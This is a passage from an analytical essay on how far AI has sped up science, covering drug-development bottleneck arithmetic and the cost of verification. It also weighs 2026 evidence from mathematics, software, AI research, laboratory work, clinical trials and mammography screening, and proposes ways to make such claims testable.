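|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Discovery instant | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Discovery 10 times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Discovery 10 times faster, trials take one year | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

Once discovery is ten times faster, speeding it up further would save less than five months, while doubling the speed of trials would save three years. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up the steps that take up at least 90% of the total time.

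Amodei accepts this reasoning but disputes the value of p. He says critics imagine AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them and invents new ways of measuring. He also expects trials of very effective drugs to take about a year, which corresponds to the last row of the table. He accepts that experiments involve an unavoidable delay but thinks researchers could run very many at once.

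The formula gives the time one project takes, not how many projects finish each year. If hospitals could run ten times as many trials, ten times as many drugs could complete trials each year, though the first would still take 6.4 years. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and many experiments fail the first time.

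### What better candidates are worth

The formula also leaves out failure. More than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail, according to Leiden. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10% succeed, so regulators approve ten. If AI helped companies choose better drugs and 20% succeeded, regulators would approve 20. Patients would get twice as many new drugs for the same spending on trials, though no drug would arrive sooner.

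Leiden says that Vertex has raised its success rate above 70%, compared with 10% to 20% for the industry, by working only on diseases where genetic evidence or existing drugs had already shown which biological target mattered. The rest of medicine can't simply copy this approach, because many diseases have no such target yet. Vertex's record suggests that more drugs fail because companies chose the wrong target than because the drugs didn't act on the right one.

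The physician and investor David Shaywitz reaches a similar conclusion in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender that Shaywitz co-wrote, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of drug development. Raising the success rate of trials had the largest effect, especially in Phase II, where companies usually get their first good evidence of whether a drug works in patients.

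One reason is that Phase II has the most room for improvement. Suppose 60% of drugs pass Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 30% pass Phase II, and 55% pass Phase III, which tests the drug in many more patients. About 10% then pass all three. Doubling the Phase II rate to 60% would double the number of approvals. Even a perfect record in Phase III would raise the overall rate only to 18%.

Much of the work on AI is at the other end of the process, where data are plentiful, and looks for ligands, molecules that bind to a chosen protein. Public databases already list over a million biologically active ligands, while companies market only a few thousand drugs. A drug must also reach the right tissue at a safe dose and make patients better. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies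 this decade, and that few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II. Drugs take so long to test that some of that money may not have had time to pay off.

### What more candidates can cost

More ideas can make a field less productive if its testing capacity stays the same. Suppose laboratories can test 100 candidates a year and researchers propose 100, of which ten would work. AI then adds 900 a year, of which 5%, or 45, would work. The pool now has 55 good candidates, but the laboratories can still test only 100 a year. The queue therefore grows by 900 a year, and after three years it would take 27 years to clear even if no new candidates arrived. If researchers pick at random from all 1,000 candidates, they test only 5.5 good ones a year on average, down from ten.

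The results also become less reliable. Suppose a test passes 80% of the candidates that work and 5% of those that don't. Before AI, the laboratories would have reported 8 true successes and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of the reported successes would have been real. With AI, they would report 4.4 true successes and 4.7 false ones, so only 48% would be real.

Ranking the candidates before testing them can reverse both effects. The table shows what happens if researchers test a model's 100 top-ranked candidates, assuming the model's scores for good and bad candidates follow bell curves of the same width.

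| How researchers choose 100 candidates | Good candidates among them | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, when only 100 existed | 10 | 64% |
| At random from 1,000 | 5.5 | 48% |
| Ranking with an AUC of 0.63 | 11 | 66% |
| Ranking with an AUC of 0.80 | 23 | 83% |
| Ranking with an AUC of 0.90 | 35 | 89% |

In 2020, the best of the 12 drug rankings by Morselli Gysi and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.63. With a ranking that weak, laboratories given ten times as many ideas would test about as many good candidates as before. With an AUC of 0.90, the same laboratories would test more than three times as many. An AI system that generates ideas therefore also needs to be good at judging them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that only 38% reported any method for checking whether an idea is new.

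Researchers with a long queue of candidates may test each one less thoroughly instead of making it wait. This happened in the pandemic, when hospitals ran hundreds of drug trials that were too small to show whether the drugs worked.

### The cost of verification

The most general form of this argument is that a field's progress depends on how much time and money it takes to find out whether an idea is right. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 review by Zitnik, Ada Fang and three others, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better computer programs. In the latter two, checking a candidate solution is almost free and often immediate, and AI has improved results on problems that had been open for decades by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and gives researchers only part of the information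 they want.

A little arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. If g is the cost of generating a candidate, v is the cost of verifying it and q is the share of candidates that are right, then:

cost of one true result = (g + v) ÷ q

Suppose a mathematical idea costs $1,000 of an expert's time, a computer can check it for $1, and one idea in 100 is right. Each true result then costs about $100,000. If AI generates ideas for $1 each, the cost drops to $200. Even if the AI's ideas are ten times less likely to be right, a true result costs only $2,000.

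Suppose a drug candidate costs $10 million to find and $50 million to test, and one in ten works. Each successful drug then costs $600 million on average. If AI cuts the cost of finding a candidate to $1 million, a successful drug still costs $510 million, a saving of 15%. If the new candidates are also half as likely to work, the cost rises to $1.02 billion. So AI can be useful in mathematics even if most of its ideas are wrong, but in medicine, candidates that are cheaper to find and slightly worse can make each successful drug more expensive.

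This makes mathematics a poor guide to how fast medicine will advance. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first and that other fields will follow at rates that depend on how well they remove their testing bottlenecks. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that a physical experiment, unlike a proof checker, produces a result that somebody has to interpret. Even in mathematics, a computer can check a proof easily only if somebody has written it in a form the computer can read.

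Biology has quick tests too, but they often measure the wrong thing. In 2020 laboratories could quickly show that a drug stopped the coronavirus in monkey kidney cells, but many of the drugs that passed did not help patients. Shaywitz quotes the drug researcher Jack Scannell as saying that feeding AI data from poor biological models only increases the number of wrong answers per second. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, fears that for now AI may mostly produce failures faster in medicine generally. She expects AI to transform human health eventually, but thinks biologists have measured too little of human disease for it to find the cures in existing data.

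### Can AI speed up the testing?

The main counterargument is that testing can get faster too. Amodei expects physical experiments and regulation to hold AI back at first, until it finds ways around them. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If researchers could have made such discoveries sooner, the limit was insight, and AI could supply more of it.

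CRISPR is a good example, but Amodei chose it knowing how it turned out. Nobody has a list of the ideas that looked equally promising in the 1980s but would have wasted 25 years of work. His tenfold estimate is also a guess, as he says himself.

Automated laboratories are the most concrete way to speed up experiments. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target. A fast laboratory test let the agents learn from one round before designing the next. When a test against several targets showed that many strands stuck to more than one, the agents worked out the cause from the raw data and switched to strands of other shapes. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a larger system, Genesis, a robotic laboratory unrelated to the US programme. It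 aims to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day in tiny vessels for growing cells.

Such loops are still uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* counts a loop as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker determines how the system revises its next hypothesis. ChatBattery, a system for designing battery materials, did not qualify because its laboratory test came at the end and only confirmed the final choice. A strand of DNA that sticks to its target is also still far from being a medicine. Faster laboratories would shorten the four years of discovery in the earlier example, but they would shorten the six years of trials only if laboratory results predicted what happens in patients.

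Researchers could shorten trials by relying on an earlier signal, such as a simulation or a biomarker (a measurement that predicts how a patient will fare). But they first have to show that the signal is reliable, which usually means following patients for as long as before. Shaywitz worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck nearly two decades ago. He recalls that teams needed a great deal of evidence before they would drop a drug because of a biomarker, and regulators demand far more before they accept one as the main result of a trial. Companies also have only a weak incentive to pay for this validation, because it helps their competitors too. Public funders could pay instead, and once a biomarker is accepted, every later trial that uses it could be shorter.

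AI can also help with running the trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points to programs that search medical records for suitable patients, which otherwise takes staff many hours. Anthropic's founders say their models cut the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes. If that saves six months in a ten-year process, the process becomes about 5% shorter. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will help only with small tasks like these, while the hard work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients stays as slow as ever.

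Even if AI removed all the administrative delay from trials, the speedup would be limited. Suppose recruitment, negotiation and paperwork take two of the six years of trials, and treating and following patients takes the other four. If AI eliminated those two years and also made discovery ten times faster, the drug would take 4.4 years instead of ten, a speedup of 2.3 times. The other four years would remain because they depend on how fast the disease develops, and more computing power cannot make Alzheimer's progress sooner in the patients who received a placebo.

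Much better drugs would shorten even that part, at least for some diseases. Amodei points out that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work. In the earlier example, a trial of a drug that reduces deaths by a fifth needed about 3,000 patients per group. If the drug halved deaths, about 400 per group would be enough. This may be the best argument for a large speed-up in medicine, because AI that found stronger drugs would both raise the success rate and reduce the testing each drug needs. The argument depends on AI finding such drugs, which the systems of 2020 rarely did.

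Rules can also change under pressure. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and argues that about two would have been enough. But those trials finished early partly because the virus was infecting so many people. Robert Nelsen, an investor at Arch Venture Partners, told Axios that the industry needs regulatory reform to move faster. Reform would also speed up drugs discovered without AI, so a forecaster should not credit AI with all the time that reform saves.

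## Where has AI sped up science since 2025?

AI has sped up mathematics more than any other science, and in 2026 it solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The gains in software and in AI research are smaller or harder to measure. Scientists in other fields say AI saves them several hours a week, but many also have more ideas waiting to be tested. In medicine, an AI tool for reading mammograms did well in a large randomised trial, while drugs discovered with AI seem to fail about as often as other drugs once companies test whether they work. With some exceptions, this fits the argument that AI helps most where results are easy to check.

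The fields below run from the cheapest checks to the most expensive. The times are rough.

| Field | How people check a result | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer or a specialist goes through the proof | Hours to months |
| Software | Automated tests run the program, then users decide whether they want it | Minutes for tests, months for users |
| AI research | A company trains a model and scores it on benchmarks | Days to months |
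| Laboratory science | Somebody does an experiment | Weeks to years |
| Medicine | Doctors treat patients and follow them | Years |

### Mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

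In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard type of logic problem takes a computer exponentially long to solve. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on this assumption. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

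People had worked on these problems for decades, so AI almost certainly brought some of the answers forward by years, though it is harder to say how many. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours do not include all the thinking behind the result. But he and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for the proof they released in November, which needs no outside force on the fluid.

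Famous proofs are also selected successes. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a better guide to how often AI succeeds, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. A company can tolerate a 91% failure rate at three hours per problem more easily than a mathematician who spends months on each one.

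OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). At least 0.4% of the manuscripts were therefore flawed, and the true share may be higher, since nobody could have read them all carefully in a day.

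About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean rejects sign errors, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, explains why "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to.

The main risk is that the code proves something other than what the paper claims. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If somebody writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite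 simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked them all.

OpenAI's release contains 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. People had not done all the remaining checks, but Xena has no reason to think they would fail.

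Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. The mathematician Anthropic asked to look at it ran out of memory on his own machine, and could complete the check only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

That still takes far less effort than reading. About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts came without code. If each took two weeks to check, one specialist would need more than 15 years to get through them all. Mathematics therefore also has a backlog, which consists of proofs that people have yet to read.

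AI is shortening that queue as well. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Taylor uses AI to translate his own papers into Lean, and links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) say that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems. They welcome using it to formalise mathematics but want this done slowly, because they fear that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

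### Software

Software has sped up less than mathematics even though a developer can test a program in minutes, so quick checks can't be all that matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula suggests why. If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what users complain about. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough because the 180% increase in coding is the largest effect the researchers found and may not describe the same developers as the 30% increase in releases. Some of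 the extra code may also have gone into bigger releases rather than more of them.

The download figure is the most discouraging of the three because it comes closest to measuring whether anyone benefited. But scientists write a lot of software for their own use, and a program that only one laboratory needs can be valuable even if few people download it.

### Research on AI itself

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

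Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates. METR based them mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
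| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so Anthropic's real progress looks smaller in the comparison.

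METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would then be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

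That extrapolation relies on about a year of faster progress at one company. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. And the estimate covers well-specified tasks. Agents did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, so much of the speed-up may come from AI carrying out experiments that people planned.

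By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

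Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term more loosely than Mowshowitz, to mean AI helping people design, train and debug its successors. The two statements may be compatible, because a laboratory may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace if each improvement takes more work than the last. The safety assessment is better evidence than the interview about the company's success, because it states what Google measured.

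### What working scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, examined 15 million conversations with the Gemini chatbot and about 2,700 specialised scientific models. It also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

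Somebody who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week does the same work in 38 hours, and so could do about 18% more in the full 45. That would be a substantial gain across a whole profession, but far less than the tenfold speed-ups that AI companies have forecast. The estimate may also be too high or too low, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. People are probably no better at timing themselves now, though the tools have improved enormously since then.

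About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. They also found substantial demand for help checking AI's output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping less in the laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that discovery is still held back by the kinds of task AI may not yet do well.

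A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad if scientists and their AI tools can rank the ideas well, but the survey's backlog figures don't show whether they can.

OpenAI's own study supports the view that AI has changed desk work most. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise, so they spend some of the time they save on supervising the AI.

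In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more optimistic about AI than other scientists. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers another 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for how AI could accelerate research. All three studies involve companies that sell AI to scientists. Their usage data are still valuable because nobody else has them, but hours saved and messages sent don't measure discoveries.

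### Hypotheses and materials in the laboratory

In laboratory science, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. The best known involves Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. In early 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After years of experiments, the team already knew that the DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, but had not published the finding. Within two days, the system listed this explanation first among its suggestions.

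The result was impressive but less independent than it first seemed. New Scientist later reported that the system could draw on a 2023 paper by Penadés's team containing an important part of the answer. The exercise also saved no time, because the team had already finished its experiments. If Penadés had received the suggestion at the start, his team could have avoided some unsuccessful approaches, but it would still have needed the experiment that proved the idea.

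Other suggestions led to new experiments. A Stanford team asked the same system for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It proposed three types of drug, two of which reduced signs of scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that suggested ripasudil, a Japanese eye drug, for a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments, and the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris, a process thought to fail in the disease. Moran reports a broader claim for Biomni, another AI research assistant, built at Stanford, in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*.

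These systems proposed ideas that worked in cells or tissue, but many drugs that later failed against COVID-19 had also worked at that stage. Shaywitz adds that the same experiment can turn out differently in another laboratory, for reasons that seemed incidental. The published cases also leave out most of the failures. Two successes out of three is a good rate for a single project, but nobody knows how many suggestions scientists have tried and dropped without publishing the result.

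The evidence on new materials is worse. According to AI as Normal Technology, the robotic laboratory that reported making 41 new materials in 2023 had misidentified most of them. The main evidence that AI makes materials scientists more productive has also been discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, described an experiment in which 1,018 scientists at a large company took part, and reported that those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists and journalists cited it widely. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

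The most precise estimate anyone had of how much AI sped up laboratory science was worthless, and it circulated for six months because other researchers could not easily check it. That affair had nothing to do with AI's abilities, and AI may well be helping materials scientists.

### Drugs in clinical trials

Drugs discovered with AI have done well in phase 1 trials but no better than average in phase 2. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest count, covering trials completed by the end of 2023.

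| Phase | Main question | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Compared with the industry's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough to continue? | 21 of 24 (88%) | Clearly better |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 4 of 10 (40%) | About the same |

Ten drugs are too few to be conclusive, since the true Phase II success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. But more recent reports describe a similar pattern. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few AI drugs have reached trials, that they tend to do better than others in Phase I, and that this advantage might not last. This would make sense if AI is better at designing safe, drug-like molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

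The most advanced test of AI in both roles is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. AI helped pick the target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. Only 18 patients received that dose and 17 received placebo, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit. Bilodeau lists VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, among the field's high-profile setbacks because it failed to get beyond an early trial.

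A few products that could be called AI drugs have succeeded in Phase III trials. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two. Chemists designed it with software that mostly simulates the physics of molecules and uses machine learning to cover more of them, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Primack and Rychlewski consider a cancer treatment by Moderna and Merck the most notable late-stage use of AI. An algorithm selects up to 34 mutations from each patient's tumour, and Moderna encodes them in a personal mRNA vaccine. Patients receive the vaccine alongside Keytruda, an established cancer drug. By September 2026 the companies had announced that the combination met its goals in a Phase III melanoma trial for reducing both the return of the cancer and its spread to distant parts of the body.

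AI does something here that people could hardly do by hand for every patient, although this success does not show that AI sped up the search for a drug. One trial also tests the whole procedure, so Moderna does not need a new trial for each patient's vaccine, even though each vaccine is different.

AI's effect is still hard to see across the drug industry as a whole. Shaywitz and his co-authors ask why AI is visible everywhere in drug companies except in their productivity statistics, and call its clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They also point out that earlier advances, including genome sequencing, did not obviously raise the industry's overall productivity.

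### A mammogram trial and a simulated clinic

The best evidence that AI can improve medical care comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest, guided by the program's marks on suspicious areas.

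| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms did not increase, and interim results showed that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. That reduction alone might justify the program for a health service short of radiologists.

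The benefit to patients is less certain. Cancers found between screenings matter because they tend to be more aggressive and because the last screening missed some of them. They were 12% less common with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse on this measure, and they did.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, may also overstate the benefit. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Even without that drop of 11, the share would have risen to 78.4%, so most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would have become dangerous after the trial's follow-up ended, and finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 had not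 yet spread into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. Telling the dangerous cancers from the harmless ones would take many more years of follow-up.

Microsoft found a much larger advantage for AI in diagnosis, but in a much easier setting. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

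Gaps of 33 and 47 percentage points are too large to be explained by the details of the test. As a measure of diagnostic reasoning, the study is far stronger than anything published about COVID-19 models in 2020. But it involved no patients. In a simulation, the answer to a question is already in the file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or get worse while waiting for a scan. On the five-level scale of contribution, there is strong evidence that MAI-DxO has reached the second level, good performance on new cases. The mammography program has reached the fourth level, because it changed which women doctors called back for more tests, and it may have reached the fifth.

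The mammography program used the same kind of neural network as the models that read COVID-19 scans. Its trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, when researchers were still publishing those models, so newer AI does not explain the program's success.

Screening clinics had stored digital mammograms for many years, and biopsies and cancer registries later showed which women had the disease. The developers could therefore train their program on images from many clinics, using the same clinics for women with and without cancer. Most COVID-19 teams had to take images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. Breast cancer also looks much the same from year to year, while COVID-19 changed with each variant and vaccine.

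The program also had a defined job. Radiologists already had to read every mammogram, and the program's score determined whether one or two of them would read it. Doctors with access to a swab test had no comparable need for a program to read scans for COVID-19. The trial compared the program with clinics' usual practice, and random assignment made the two groups alike in everything except the use of AI. Learning to recognise a particular clinic's machines would therefore not have improved the program's results in the trial.

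The trial took almost five years from the first woman enrolled to the final results in January 2026. A similar trial of a model for reading COVID-19 scans, begun in spring 2020, could have been much shorter because patients recover or die within weeks. But hardly any team had a model worth testing.

### How well the cost of checking explains the pattern

The argument about the difficulty of verification fits the evidence in the fields where checking is easiest and hardest. AI has solved old problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but has so far done little to change how many drugs succeed. The scientists' growing backlogs also fit the argument.

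The cost of checking results explains the cases in between less well. Programmers can test code far more cheaply than Anthropic can train a model, yet software releases rose by 30% while Anthropic's pace may have doubled. This is partly because a test only checks whether a program does what its developer intended, and finding out whether anybody wants the program is slow and expensive. So calling a whole field cheap or expensive to check can be misleading. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also do similar work with similar checks but reported different results, so something besides verification must matter, even if it is only how each company measures progress.

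Protein structures are a clearer exception. Determining one in the laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold learned to predict them well. Shaywitz attributes this to decades of experiments that had supplied the correct structures for training. He suggests that AI does best when it has enough relevant data, a precise goal, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback. Mathematics has all of these, so it is hard to tell how much of AI's success there comes from this kind of feedback alone. AI still succeeded in mammography, which had the data and the goal but lacked quick feedback.

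Mammography also shows that the expense of a trial matters less when the tool it tests can be reused. After one trial, clinics can use the program on millions of later mammograms, provided they watch for drift. A drug company has to pay for new trials for every new drug. AI may therefore improve medicine sooner through tools that doctors use repeatedly than through many new treatments.

Slow testing also delays the evidence on whether AI has sped up science. Most of the AI-discovered drugs with Phase II results by late 2026 came from projects that began around 2020 and used the AI of that time. If 2026 models are much better at choosing targets, companies will not learn this from their own trials until the early 2030s.

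## How can a claim that AI speeds up science be tested?

Anyone can test a claim that AI speeds up science if it specifies what will be measured, by when, against what comparison, and who will judge the result. Most public claims leave out at least two of these. A high score that developers report for their own tool is weak evidence, because useless tools usually have high scores too. Success on cases whose answers nobody could have looked up is much stronger evidence. It is harder to measure whether a whole science has sped up, and nobody seems to have run a large enough experiment to do so.

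### Turning a slogan into a question

The Genesis Mission aims to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". This target has a size and a deadline, but it doesn't specify what to count, what to compare the count with, or who decides whether the target has been met. The table rewrites the target for one field, medicines.

| Element | Original target | Testable version |
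|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Productivity and impact" | New drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, per billion dollars of company research spending after inflation |
| Deadline | Within a decade | Average for 2031 to 2035 |
| Comparison | None | At least twice the average for 2020 to 2024 |
| Judge | None | Three health economists, named now, who use the agency's published list |

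Drug approvals ranged from 37 to 55 a year between 2020 and 2024, so a single year's count could be misleading. Dividing approvals by research spending matters because companies can get more drugs just by spending more on research. The number of scientific papers would be a worse measure, since AI makes papers easy to write whether or not they contain anything new.

A supporter of the programme could fairly object to this version because many of the drugs approved by 2035 will have been in development before the programme began. Counting drugs that pass Phase II trials would show any effect sooner. The two sides should agree on a measure before the results arrive, because afterwards each will prefer the one that favours it.

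Meeting the rewritten target also wouldn't show that AI was the cause. If regulators started accepting smaller trials, approvals might double without any help from AI. Testing the effect of AI itself requires comparing drugs discovered with and without it that entered trials in the same years, under the same rules.

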